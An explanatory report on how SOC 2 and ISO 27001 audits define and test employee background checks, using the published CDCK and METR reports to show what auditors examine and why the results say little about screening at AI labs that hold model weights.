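# How SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits test employee screening, and what the results say about AI labs

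## What a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate are

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are two kinds of security audit. Software and cloud companies use them to show customers that they protect the data and systems in their care, as do AI labs, which sell access to their models. A SOC 2 audit produces a long report by an accounting firm, while an ISO 27001 audit produces a short certificate from a firm that audits companies against international standards. Both audits cover subjects from passwords to data centre locks, and both touch on screening, which is everything a company does to verify a person's identity, history and suitability before and during employment.

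A company usually seeks a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate because a customer wants independent proof of its security before handing over data. In both systems, the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, while the customers who rely on the result have no say in the choice. This creates a conflict of interest, and both systems have rules to address it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2, requires accountants to be independent of the companies they examine, and it warns that a firm that also designs or installs a client's information systems may put that independence at risk. The standards body ISO (2024) includes a clause on impartiality and conflicts of interest in its rules for certifiers. Under both sets of rules, an unhappy client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

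### The SOC 2 report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, the AICPA's name for a family of examinations that accountants carry out. This report does not cover SOC 1, which concerns financial reporting. Accountants came to security audits from auditing financial statements, where they had long tested whether a company's internal safeguards worked. The AICPA (2022) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that many accounting firms now employ technology and security specialists alongside their accountants.

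A control is a measure a company says it takes to reduce a risk, such as a password rule, a locked server room or a check on new hires. A criterion is a general requirement that the company's controls must meet. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) sets out the criteria for SOC 2. Criterion CC6.4, for example, requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities and protected information to authorised people, but the company decides how. Civilized Discourse Construction Kit (CDCK), a firm that hosts online discussion forums, keeps a list of the people who may enter its data centres, and its infrastructure team reviews their access every quarter. The AICPA intended this freedom, and told the Commission that the criteria "do not require organizations to implement a specific array of controls".

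The CDCK example comes from *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System*, which the audit firm Schellman issued on 2 July 2026 and CDCK has published in full on its website. The report gives a good idea of what a customer receives. Schellman's letter, which contains its opinion, takes up three pages. The letter is followed by a signed statement in which CDCK's management vouches for its controls, management's description of the system, and about thirty pages of tables listing the controls Schellman tested, how it tested them and what it found. The last part contains further remarks by management, on which Schellman gives no opinion.

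So the auditor mostly judges material the company wrote. CDCK identified its own risks, chose which parts of the rulebook to apply and stated its own controls, including background checks on employees as part of hiring. (A background check is a single check on one person, usually a report that the employer buys from an outside vendor.) Schellman then gave its opinion on whether the description of the system was fair, whether the controls were designed to meet the criteria, and whether they had worked. Because the auditor assesses design, a company can't pass with controls too weak to meet the criteria, but it doesn't have to adopt the strongest version of a control. Two companies with clean reports can therefore differ a good deal in what they do.

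SOC 2 reports can also differ in how many of the criteria they cover. The criteria fall into five categories, and *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) counts 61 in total. Only the security category is compulsory, and CDCK chose only that one. The criteria most relevant to hiring are in the security category, so every SOC 2 report should include something about the company's employees.

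SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the company's controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which runs from six to eighteen months according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. CDCK's Type 2 report covers the twelve months to 31 May 2026. The difference matters a lot for hiring, because a company could write a good screening policy the week before a Type 1 audit and never apply it, whereas a Type 2 auditor can ask about a year or so of actual hires.

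Every report also has a scope, which is the set of products, systems, sites and people that the audit covers. A SOC 2 audit generally covers the system behind a particular service, so a company can have a clean report on one product while no auditor has looked at another. Suppliers may also be out of scope. CDCK rents space and servers from Amazon Web Services, Equinix and Hurricane Electric. Schellman did not examine those firms' controls, and its opinion holds only if those controls worked. The report therefore provides no evidence about how Amazon screens the people who run the servers.

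### The ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Separate firms called certification bodies certify organisations for a fee; ISO and the IEC do not certify anyone.

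A company that wants a certificate first sets the scope, which may be the whole organisation or one function or section of it. It assesses its risks and decides what to do about each. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the standard's reference controls (93 in the current edition, including screening) and states which ones the company applies and why. It may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. Auditors from the certification body read these documents, then check whether the company runs its system as described, either on site or, increasingly, by video. If the certification body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, normally for three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope, if things go wrong.

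A SOC 2 auditor reports on controls one by one. An ISO 27001 auditor also looks at controls, but judges whether the management system as a whole conforms to the standard. That system should include routines for finding and fixing failed controls, so a company can hold a valid certificate while a particular control is working badly. ISO defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk" and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

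In most countries, a national accreditation body examines the certification bodies that issue ISO 27001 certificates and accredits those that meet the international rules. In Britain, this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The rules are ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, a supplement for information security that ISO revised in 2024. They cover the auditors' competence, the time an audit should take, conflicts of interest and the contents of the certificate. According to ISO27001security, a reference site on the standards, accreditation is what makes a certificate meaningful. This seems right, because anyone can issue a certificate, and one from an unaccredited firm is only as reliable as the firm. The accreditation body checks that the certifier knows how to audit and does so properly, but it does not repeat the audit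 of each client.

SOC 2 has no exact counterpart, but the accountant's licence, the AICPA's standards and the quality reviews that accounting firms must undergo serve some of the same purpose.

### An opinion, and how far it goes

Accountants use the term "reasonable assurance" for a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. In its letter, Schellman says it planned its work to obtain reasonable assurance that CDCK's controls were sound. The controls themselves are meant to provide reasonable assurance that CDCK kept its commitments to customers, such as keeping their data confidential. A reader of the opinion can therefore be fairly sure that the controls made it fairly likely that the company kept its promises.

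The opinion also includes the words "in all material respects", which allow for failures that the auditor considers too small to matter. An exception is a sampled case in which a control did not work as stated. If exceptions are serious enough to stop the company from meeting a criterion, the auditor qualifies the opinion by stating a reservation in it. Otherwise the opinion is unqualified, and the exceptions appear only in the tables at the back of the report.

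Exceptions are common. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) reviews more than 400 reports that the firm's British arm issued between 2021 and 2023. It found no exceptions in 41 per cent of the Type 1 reports, but in only 2 per cent of the Type 2 reports. KPMG warns against reading the Type 1 figure as a sign of better reports, because the auditor typically looks at a single instance of each control. The firm qualified its opinion in about 20 per cent of all reports, so unless Type 2 reports were a small minority, most of them must have contained exceptions and still carried a clean opinion. A customer who reads only the opinion can therefore miss most of what the auditor found. The figures are a poor guide to the exact rates among software companies, because they cover one firm's clients, mostly in financial services, and about half the reports followed a standard for controls over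 financial reporting.

None of this guarantees security. The AICPA told the Commission that nobody can guarantee the prevention of breaches. Schellman's passage on inherent limitations mentions "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls", and cautions that controls that worked during the audit period may stop working after it. The second warning matters for hiring because a report on the year to May 2026 is not evidence about a person who joined in June. The Journal of Accountancy notes that a customer who obtains a report remains responsible for its own risks.

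### Who may read them

The AICPA restricts the full SOC 2 report to certain readers. Schellman's report on CDCK, which uses typical wording, is "intended solely for the information and use of" CDCK, its customers during the period, business partners exposed to the system, accountants working for any of these, prospective customers and partners, and regulators. These readers must also know enough about the service, internal controls and their limitations, and the criteria. In practice a company usually sends its report to a customer or serious prospect who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and journalists and researchers have no right to see it.

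The AICPA restricts who may read a SOC 2 report mainly because people who don't know the company and its system are likely to misunderstand the report. It also advises companies not to describe their systems in so much detail that an attacker could use the description. The restriction still applies to CDCK's report, even though CDCK published it. On an opening page, Schellman warns that anyone outside the list of permitted readers who gets hold of the report uses it at their own risk and may not rely on it. An outsider therefore has no recourse against Schellman if the report turns out to be wrong.

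The SOC 3 report is meant for the general public. The accounting firm Moss Adams describes it as essentially a smaller-scale SOC 2 report. It contains the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked, but not the detailed account of the tests and their results. A reader interested in background checks would learn whether the controls as a whole met the criteria, but not how many new employees the auditor looked at or whether the company had failed to check some of them.

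A company can show its ISO 27001 certificate to anyone, and many post theirs online. The certificate gives the company's name, a brief description of the scope, the standard, the dates, and usually the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors worked from. The Statement shows whether the company applies the screening control, but both it and the auditors' report stay private unless the company chooses to share them.

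Hiring decisions are unusually important at an AI lab. The lab's most valuable asset is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on sufficiently powerful computers without the lab's permission or safeguards. One employee with the right access could copy them, and the lab couldn't get the copy back.

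## What the two standards ask of employee screening

ISO and the AICPA wrote their hiring rules for companies of every kind, and neither has a rule for people with access to something like model weights. ISO 27001 has one control on screening. SOC 2 covers it through two general criteria, on integrity and competence, and a sentence of guidance about considering a person's background. ISO's text is more demanding, but under both standards the audited company largely decides what a check includes.

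### The ISO 27001 control, phrase by phrase

ISO 27001's screening control is number 6.1 in Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls, so auditors usually call it A.6.1. It is one sentence long, and O'Reilly's *ISO 27001 Controls*, a handbook on implementing and auditing the standard, reprints it in full.

A company that applies the control must carry out "background verification checks", but ISO doesn't specify which ones. Verification means confirming facts about a person, so an interviewer's good impression of a CV wouldn't count. Both a phone call to one former employer and a search of court records in four countries are verification.

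The checks apply to "all candidates to become personnel". Read literally, this includes applicants who never get an offer, though in practice companies check the people they intend to hire. A company may check some people more thoroughly than others, but "all" means it may not skip someone because they used to work with the founder or have to start on Monday. ISO 27002, a companion standard that gives advice on each control, uses "personnel" for anyone who works under the organisation's direction, including temporary staff and contractors.

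The company must do the checks "prior to joining the organization". If a new employee's results arrive in her third week, the company has not followed the control, even if the results are fine.

ISO 27001 also requires companies to carry out these checks "on an ongoing basis", but it sets no interval. One company might search criminal records for its whole staff every year, while another checks again only when somebody moves into a sensitive job, and both could claim to comply. For an AI lab, this may be the most important part of the requirement, because a check before hiring can't detect debts, grievances or an approach from a foreign government that come two years later.

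Companies must take into account "applicable laws, regulations and ethics". Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer may handle data on criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law allows it, so a criminal record search that is routine in much of the United States may be illegal in parts of Europe. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to get a candidate's written permission before they buy a report from a background check company. ISO doesn't define "ethics", so each company presumably decides for itself whether, for example, it is fair to read a candidate's old social media posts.

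Finally, the checks must be proportional to the needs of the business, the classification of the information the person will have access to, and "the perceived risks". Classification means the labels a company puts on information according to how sensitive it is, such as public, internal or secret. A person with access to secret information should therefore get a more thorough check than one who sees only the public website. At an AI lab, model weights would presumably have the highest classification, so the control supports a demand for more thorough checks on the people who can copy them. Because the perceived risks are the risks as the company sees them, a company that underestimates a risk can run minimal checks that are still proportional to its estimate. An auditor can challenge the estimate, but ISO provides no scale that matches checks to levels of risk.

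### What changed from the 2013 edition

Most of this was already in control 7.1.1 of the previous edition of ISO 27001, from 2013. That control also required checks on all candidates, within the bounds of law and ethics and in proportion to the same three factors. It differed in three ways. It applied to "candidates for employment", and only the accompanying guidance mentioned contractors. Only the heading above the control, "Prior to employment", specified when to screen. The control also did not mention repeating a check.

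Only the last difference is substantial. Under the 2013 edition, a company could check each person just once, when hiring them. Certified companies had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, and accredited certificates under the old edition are no longer valid. So a company that shows a customer an accredited certificate today should be able to explain how it rechecks its staff, unless it has excluded the control.

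ISO's February 2024 amendment to the 2022 edition only made companies consider whether climate change is relevant to their management system, and did not change the screening control. ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, so the next review of this edition is due by 2027.

### The checks that ISO 27002 suggests

A company that wants to know what a background verification check might include can turn to ISO 27002. Where the law permits, it suggests that companies:

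- obtain satisfactory references, both professional and personal
- verify that the person's CV is complete and accurate
- confirm the academic and professional qualifications that the person claims
- verify the person's identity independently, for example from a passport
- carry out more detailed checks, such as a review of credit history or criminal records, on people who will take on critical roles

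O'Reilly lists similar possible elements (identity, CV, qualifications and character references) and adds that legal constraints may determine the type and depth of the checks.

In ISO 27002, a criminal records search is an extra for critical roles, so a company could follow the basic list for most of its staff without searching their criminal records. Many Americans would take "background check" to mean that search, and an American customer who reads "we conduct background checks in line with ISO 27001" might well assume the company does it.

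Under ISO 27002, a company that gets staff through a supplier should also include the screening requirements in its contract with that supplier. If the company can't finish a check in time, it should delay the person's start, hold back equipment or limit access until the results are in. It should repeat checks periodically, depending on how critical the person's role is. This partly clarifies "on an ongoing basis", though ISO 27002 gives no number of years between checks.

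All of this is guidance. ISO 27002 uses "should" throughout, where ISO 27001 uses "shall", and certification bodies audit companies against ISO 27001. An auditor therefore can't record a nonconformity (a finding that the company failed to meet a requirement) just because the company never calls referees. The auditor can ask how the company decided which checks were proportional, though, and a company that does much less than the ISO 27002 list will need a better answer than one that follows it. The list therefore probably has a good deal of indirect influence on what companies do.

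### When a company may leave the control out

A company doesn't have to apply A.6.1 simply because it appears in Annex A, even though the control's text uses the word "shall". The company first assesses its risks and chooses the controls it needs from any source. It then checks those controls against Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything necessary, and the Statement of Applicability gives its reasons for leaving out any Annex A control.

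A company may therefore exclude A.6.1 if it can show that it doesn't need screening to reduce its risks to a level it accepts, and if no law or contract requires screening. The clearest case is a consultant who works alone and has no plans to hire. A company whose employees can read customers' data would find the exclusion much harder to justify. It could try to argue that it accepts the risk of unscreened staff, since ISO 27001 lets managers accept a risk instead of treating it, but a competent certification body should ask how it reached that decision.

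National law is a weak reason to exclude the screening control. The control already allows for legal limits, so if a country forbids employers to search criminal records, the company should check something else there. Outsourcing is also a weak reason, because if a staffing agency checks the company's temporary workers, the company still needs the control and the agency carries it out on its behalf.

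### The SOC 2 criteria

The criteria relevant to screening are CC1.1 and CC1.4. They belong to a series on the control environment, the accountants' term for the standards, structures and attitudes in a company on which its other controls depend. The AICPA took the series from a framework by an American body, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Companies use COSO's work on internal control mainly for financial reporting, and this origin helps explain why the wording of the criteria is so general.

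CC1.1 requires that a company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values". For each criterion, the AICPA supplies points of focus that illustrate what meeting it might involve. The five for CC1.1 concern the example that directors and managers set, the company's standards of conduct, how it judges people against those standards, how it handles breaches, and whether it takes contractors into account in all this. They are about how people behave once they work for the company, and none mentions finding out about a person before hiring.

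CC1.4 requires a commitment "to attract, develop, and retain competent individuals in alignment with objectives". Four of its seven points of focus come from COSO and cover policies, competence, training and succession. The AICPA added the other three. One of these, "Considers the Background of Individuals", is the closest SOC 2 comes to requiring background checks. It describes a company that considers the background of "potential and existing personnel, contractors, and vendor employees" when it decides whether to employ or keep them.

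The SOC 2 wording covers more people than ISO's 2013 control because it includes existing staff and suppliers' employees. But its verb is "considers", which applies equally to a manager who calls a candidate's previous employer and to one who reads a long criminal record and hires the person anyway.

A point of focus is not a requirement. The AICPA states in its introduction to the criteria that using them "does not require an assessment of whether each point of focus is addressed". Some points may not suit a particular company, and management may adapt them or add others. When the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, it did not change the criteria and repeated that the points are not requirements, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). EY's summary of the main changes includes risk assessment, monitoring, access to systems and privacy,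 but not hiring.

The points of focus still matter. EY advises companies to consider whether each new point applies to them, and whether they need others that the AICPA hasn't listed. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, another accounting firm's guide to the 2022 changes, explains that the company and its auditor should determine whether the company's controls materially meet the criteria. The result therefore depends on the auditor's judgement. As the criteria are written, a company without any background checks could satisfy CC1.4 if it persuaded its auditor that other measures, such as references and a probation period, were enough. Such companies are probably rare, because auditors have come to expect background checks.

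### The claim that SOC 2 sets a 30-day deadline

Companies preparing for their first audit often learn about SOC 2 from firms that sell compliance software, whose guides can make the rules sound much firmer than they are. For example, Bonnie (2021) claims in *4 Reasons Background Checks are Essential for a Successful SOC 2 Report*, an article for the software firm Secureframe, that SOC 2 requires all US employees to have a background check "completed within 30 days of employment".

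The AICPA's text doesn't support this. CC1.1, CC1.4 and their twelve points of focus contain no number of days and don't treat employees in the United States differently. Bonnie gives no source for the deadline. The article also puts background checks under CC1.1, while the AICPA deals with a person's background under CC1.4. A few lines before the 30-day claim, Bonnie writes that an auditor will probably pick a handful of employees and ask for evidence that each one had a check before their start date. That conflicts with the 30-day claim if "within 30 days of employment" means up to 30 days after the person starts, but not if it means no more than 30 days before.

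The 30-day deadline may come from companies' own controls. A company might write that it completes background checks within 30 days of a person's start date, and its auditor would then test it against that wording. Someone who had seen the same wording in several reports could easily mistake it for a SOC 2 rule. This is a guess, but it fits how SOC 2 audits work. There is also a commercial interest, since the article ends by offering a free background check from a company whose product connects to Secureframe's.

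Drata, which also sells compliance software, is more careful. It tells its readers that points of focus are not mandatory controls and quotes the AICPA to that effect. But some auditors speak as loosely as Bonnie does. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes the 2022 points of focus as "new requirements" and says they "now require" companies to diagram their networks or data flows. Wolf & Company performs SOC 2 audits, so its clients may find the guidance compulsory in practice, whatever the AICPA's introduction says. The same could be true of background checks, and Bonnie is likely right that going without them "is sure to raise an eyebrow with your auditor". But a customer with a clean SOC 2 report can't infer from the rulebook that the company checked anyone within 30 days, or by any other deadline. The customer has to read how the company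 worded its own control.

### Who decides what a check consists of

Under both standards, the company decides what to check, how deeply and how far back, and what to do when a check turns something up. Neither ISO nor the AICPA lists findings that should rule a person out.

ISO's control limits a company's choices about screening by fixing who it must check and when, and auditors in both systems can object if those choices make no sense given the company's risks. Promises to customers are another limit, often overlooked. The AICPA tells auditors to read the SOC 2 criteria in light of the company's objectives, which include its commitments to customers in contracts and public statements, as well as relevant laws. It notes that extra commitments to individual customers can lead to extra controls. For example, a bank that doesn't like a supplier's screening can write criminal record checks into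 the contract, and the supplier may then need a control to match.

The first argument for letting each company choose its own checks is proportionality. A graphic designer and a database administrator pose different risks, so a standard that required the same checks for both would either waste money on the designer or check the administrator too little. National laws also differ, and ISO, which publishes for the whole world, couldn't require searches that are illegal in some of its member countries. Small companies would also struggle with a fixed list. Baker Tilly notes that the AICPA's guidance allows smaller, less complex organisations to meet its governance expectations with simpler structures, and it would be odd to allow this for the board of directors but require a firm of six people to screen its staff as a bank does. Companies that now do more than a fixed list required might also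 cut back to match it.

The main objection is that the company chooses the screening rules it is then audited against. Thorough checks cost money and slow down hiring, and AI labs compete hard for a small number of researchers who may have several offers at once. This gives a lab reason to settle for whatever its auditor will accept. The results are also hard to compare, because a company that verifies ten years of employment and one that buys the cheapest online search of criminal records can get the same certificate or opinion.

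Differences in national law are a good reason not to require criminal or credit checks, but few places, if any, bar an employer from asking to see a passport or confirming a degree with the candidate's consent. ISO could have required a few checks that are legal almost everywhere and left the rest to local law. These requirements could still be proportionate, since a standard can set a higher minimum for sensitive roles, and some other standards do prescribe particular checks.

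The present arrangement seems reasonable for an ordinary software company, because the people most likely to suffer from a bad hire are its customers, who can ask about screening and leave if they don't like the answer. It is harder to defend for an AI lab. If somebody steals a lab's model weights and misuses the model, much of the harm may fall on people who have never bought anything from the lab and have no contract through which to demand better checks. Both standards rely on the lab's own estimate of its risks, which need not include harm to those people.

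### The proposed revision of SOC 2

The AICPA may soon change the wording of its criteria. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) confirms that in August 2026 the published criteria were still those of 2017 with the 2022 points of focus, and warns companies against rebuilding their programmes around supposed "SOC 2 2026 requirements". In October the AICPA published draft new criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft reorganises the criteria, merges overlapping ones, drops some that are no longer needed and adds requirements in areas that need more attention. The draft also has new points of focus on AI, including the governance of AI systems, the management of training data, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt manipulation.

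Umesh doesn't mention hiring, so it is unclear what would happen to CC1.4 or to the sentence about a person's background. Both could easily change, because KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for a webcast on the revision, expects a move to criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, and CC1.1 and CC1.4 are currently word for word the principles that COSO wrote for internal control in general. The AI additions Umesh describes deal with how companies build and use AI systems, and don't seem to address who can copy the models.

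In November the AICPA also proposed changes to its description criteria, the rules for what management must include when it describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). For screening, these changes could matter more than the new criteria. If management had to state what each background check contains, companies could still choose their own checks, and customers could compare them.

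The AICPA is accepting comments on the draft criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Most new SOC 2 reports will therefore still use the current CC1.1 and CC1.4 for the next year or so.

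## How a SOC 2 auditor tests the background-check control

SOC 2 lets each company write its own controls, so an auditor who tests background checks starts from the company's own wording. Two published reports show how much of the testing customers can see. Schellman's Type 2 report covers CDCK, the company that hosts Discourse forums. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report, which the audit firm Insight Assurance signed on 16 December 2025. METR is a non-profit organisation with about 30 staff that assesses the catastrophic risks of AI models, and it holds confidential information about AI companies' unreleased models.

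### The company's sentence

Both companies describe their background checks in a single sentence, and the reports add little to it.

| | CDCK (Discourse) | METR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor | Schellman | Insight Assurance |
| Type and dates | Type 2, June 2025 to May 2026 | Type 1, 1 August 2025 |
| Control | "Background checks are performed for employees as a component of the hiring process." | "The company performs background checks on new employees." |
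| Auditor's test | Inspected the completed check for a sample of new employees | None |
| Result | "No exceptions noted." | None |
| Number of people in the sample | Not given | Not applicable |
| What a check contains | Not described | Not described, though the report lists Checkr as the software for background checks |

Neither sentence specifies which searches the company runs, how far back they go, when the results must arrive or what happens if they contain something worrying. The loose wording makes sense because CDCK's staff work remotely from 26 countries. The law on what an employer may look up differs by country, so a single control has to cover quite different checks.

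In its report, METR gives new staff 30 days to review its policies and finish their security training, but it sets no deadline for the background check.

Both companies list the control under CC1.1, the criterion on integrity, but the AICPA's remark about considering a person's background is under CC1.4. A customer looking for the background-check control in a report should check both.

### Judging the design

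The auditor first has to understand how the control works, typically by interviewing someone in human resources, reading the hiring policy and following one recent hire through the process, a step called a walkthrough. The auditor then considers whether the control would work if staff carried it out as described.

A Type 1 audit goes no further than this. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 and would give reasonable assurance if they operated effectively on that date. It gave no opinion on whether they did. It did have to conclude that METR had put its system in place, not just planned it. Auditors usually check this by looking at one example of each control, so METR probably showed Insight Assurance at least one completed background check. The report doesn't show this, because it lists the controls without tests or results. Insight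 Assurance signed the report four and a half months after 1 August.

In principle, the design stage should weed out shallow background checks, such as the cheapest online search a company can find. The auditor has to sign a statement that the company's controls are suitably designed, and a competent auditor shouldn't sign if an important control would detect almost nothing. Judging the design properly also requires finding out which searches the company orders. CDCK lists the quality of the people it hires among the risks it considers, so Schellman had a basis for asking whether the checks reduced that risk.

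The trouble with this argument is that Schellman's opinion covers CDCK's controls as a whole, not any single one. Schellman concluded that together they gave reasonable assurance that the company kept its commitments to customers and met its own requirements for running the service, judged by the SOC 2 criteria. CDCK has three other controls under CC1.1. Management reviews its policy statements every year, employees acknowledge the handbook and code of conduct, and they sign a confidentiality statement. These would still be evidence of a commitment to integrity even if the background checks were perfunctory.

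CDCK's commitments also give the auditor little basis for judging the checks. The company promises customers that it will protect their data in storage and in transit, take industry-standard precautions against attacks and ensure that employees keep the data confidential, but none of its listed promises covers how it vets those employees. Its listed requirements, which include password standards and sanctions for misconduct, don't mention screening. An auditor who thought the checks too shallow would have to argue that CDCK couldn't be reasonably sure of keeping its promises without better checks, which is hard to argue for a company that hosts discussion forums. If a company had promised its customers a particular depth of vetting, its auditor would have to judge the control against that promise.

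The argument should be easier to make at METR. Its most sensitive category of data includes the performance, and even the existence, of unreleased AI models, and METR has protected such data with code names, encryption and limits on what its teams can see of each other's work. One would expect it to vet people more carefully than a forum host does, and it may well do so. But its control is no more specific than CDCK's, and Insight Assurance accepted the design. Perhaps the auditor asked what the checks covered and was satisfied with the answer, or perhaps it considered their depth immaterial. Insight Assurance gives no reasons for individual controls, so a reader can't tell.

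An auditor should therefore catch extreme cases at the design stage, such as a company that gives its staff free access to customers' data without background checks or a substitute control. But the auditor can still accept a shallow check.

### The list of hires

In a Type 2 audit, the auditor next obtains the population, which for this control is the list of everyone who joined during the audit period. Schellman asks for a list exported directly from a system, such as HR software, "whenever possible". A list typed by hand is riskier because the person typing it can leave names out, by accident or on purpose.

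Schellman also examines some of the listings themselves to judge whether they are accurate and complete. An auditor might do this by watching an HR employee run the export and noting the filters used, or by comparing the number of names with the number on payroll. Payroll is a good cross-check because employees who are left off it usually report the missing pay.

A complete list is especially important for background checks because the people most likely to be missing from it are also the most likely to have skipped the check. These are people who joined by an unusual route, such as a founder's former colleague who was hired informally, or the staff of a small firm that the company bought. If they aren't on the list, the auditor can't pick them, and the sample will contain only people who went through the normal process. A customer can't rule this out from CDCK's report, because the entry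 for the background-check control doesn't include the number of people on the list or the system it came from.

The population is also limited by hiring date. Schellman's test covered employees who joined CDCK between June 2025 and May 2026, so it provides no evidence about anyone who joined earlier. For the control on acknowledging the handbook, Schellman drew separate samples of new employees and current staff. It had no reason to sample current staff for background checks, because CDCK's control concerns hiring only. A customer could look for earlier hires in CDCK's reports on previous years, if they exist, but employees who joined before a company's first Type 2 audit may never appear in a population.

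### Choosing the sample

The auditor then picks people from the list, because a company that chose the files itself could send only the good ones.

Schellman uses professional judgement to set the size of each sample. The factors it considers include the tolerable deviation rate (the share of failures it could accept and still rely on the control), the share of failures it expects to find, and the audit risk (broadly, the risk of giving a clean opinion that turns out to be wrong). It aims for samples that represent the population, and sometimes picks items by judgement instead of at random. If the population is small, it may test everyone.

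Schellman's entry for CDCK's background checks refers to "a sample of employees hired during the period" but doesn't give the sample size. CDCK must have hired somebody, because Schellman uses different wording when nothing triggered a control. The sample could be three people or thirty, and thirty clean files are much better evidence than three. A customer who cares about screening should ask CDCK how many people it hired and how many Schellman examined.

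### Inquiry, observation and inspection

For each person in the sample, the auditor needs evidence that the check took place. Schellman describes three ways to get it, and they differ a good deal in strength.

*Inquiry* means asking people who know about the control, in an interview, by phone or by email. An HR manager might tell the auditor that the company checks everybody. She may be right, but she may be describing the policy instead of the practice, or she may not know about two people who joined while she was on leave. Auditors generally don't accept inquiry alone as evidence that a control worked.

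*Observation* means watching somebody carry out a process, or looking at evidence with the staff responsible. An auditor could watch the HR manager order a check from the vendor. This would show that she has an account and knows how to use it, but not that she used it last October. People also tend to follow procedures when an auditor is in the room.

*Inspection* means examining records, such as documents, system settings, signatures or logged events. Schellman used it to test CDCK's background checks. It is the strongest of the three methods for this purpose because each record relates to a particular person and dates from the time of hiring.

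The record is usually a PDF or a page from the vendor's website. It shows the person's name, the date, the vendor and a status such as "complete" or "clear". The auditor compares the name with the list of hires and, if the control includes a deadline, the date with the person's first day. The full results may contain criminal records or old addresses, so a company may prefer to withhold them, and the auditor doesn't need them if the control only requires a check to take place. Schellman "inspected the completed background check" for each person in its sample, which could mean it read every page or only a one-line status. Schellman's entry would look the same whether or not the check was sound.

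A PDF that the company emails to the auditor is easy to edit. The auditor gets better evidence by asking the HR manager to log in to the vendor's website and open the record during a video call, which would be much harder to fake.

Auditors sometimes use a stronger method called reperformance, in which they repeat the control themselves and compare results. Schellman doesn't list it among the kinds of test it used at CDCK. For a background check, it would mean ordering a second check on the same person or phoning the university again, which would cost money and require the employee's consent, so auditors tend to rely on the vendor's record.

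### Exceptions and the opinion

If a person in the sample has no record, or a record that doesn't match the control, the auditor first asks for an explanation. The vendor may have filed the check under a maiden name. If there is no good explanation, the auditor records an exception in the results. Schellman uses the phrase "No exceptions noted" for tests without a problem. Any other wording means the control had no occasion to operate, the company changed how it applied the control, or the control failed. A customer short on time can skim the results column for anything other than that phrase.

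Published examples of a background-check exception are hard to find. Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, and a company that publishes one has little reason to choose a report with an exception. METR's report couldn't contain an exception, because Insight Assurance didn't test how the controls operated.

Suppose a company hired 40 people in a year and its auditor picked ten to test. Nine had a completed check before their first day, and the tenth person's check came back nine days after she started. If the company's control requires a completed check before the first day, the auditor should record an exception for one of the ten people. If the control instead used CDCK's wording, which requires only that checks are part of the hiring process, the auditor could reasonably note no exception for the same late check.

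A company that promises more is therefore more likely to have exceptions in its report, which gives it a reason to word its controls loosely. A customer who compares two reports by counting exceptions may prefer the company with the vaguer control.

Management can reply to exceptions, and in CDCK's report these replies go in the last part. In the invented case, management might write that the vendor was slow and that the new employee had no access to customers' data until her results arrived. Schellman doesn't test such replies, so a statement like "we have since fixed this" is the company's own claim, at least until the next audit.

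The auditor then decides whether the exception affects the opinion, which ultimately depends on whether the company still met the criterion. It considers whether the failure was a one-off, and may examine more people to find out. It also looks for other controls that make up for the gap, such as a rule that withholds access until a check is complete. Schellman notes that deviations "are not necessarily weaknesses in the total system of controls".

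One late check in ten would almost certainly not lead the auditor to qualify the opinion, because a company usually has several other controls under CC1.1. If five of the ten people had no check, the auditor would have to seriously consider qualifying the opinion, but could still decide that the company's other measures met the criterion.

### Evidence from compliance software

Many companies now collect their evidence with compliance software, which connects to their other systems, such as their cloud provider and HR software, and gathers records that the auditor can inspect. METR's list of software includes Vanta, which it describes as a compliance platform, and Checkr for background checks.

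A typical background-check test in such a program compares the list of staff with the vendor's list of checks. Each employee passes if the vendor reports a completed check or if somebody has uploaded proof of one. METR doesn't state in its report whether Vanta reads Checkr's records or somebody at METR uploads them.

The program can cover every employee instead of a sample, and it can flag a missing check within days, while the company can still act. A status that comes directly from the vendor is also harder to fake than a PDF. But the test only reads a status, so it shows no more about what the check contained than an auditor's glance at a PDF does. It can also give the wrong result if somebody has marked an employee as exempt or uploaded the wrong file.

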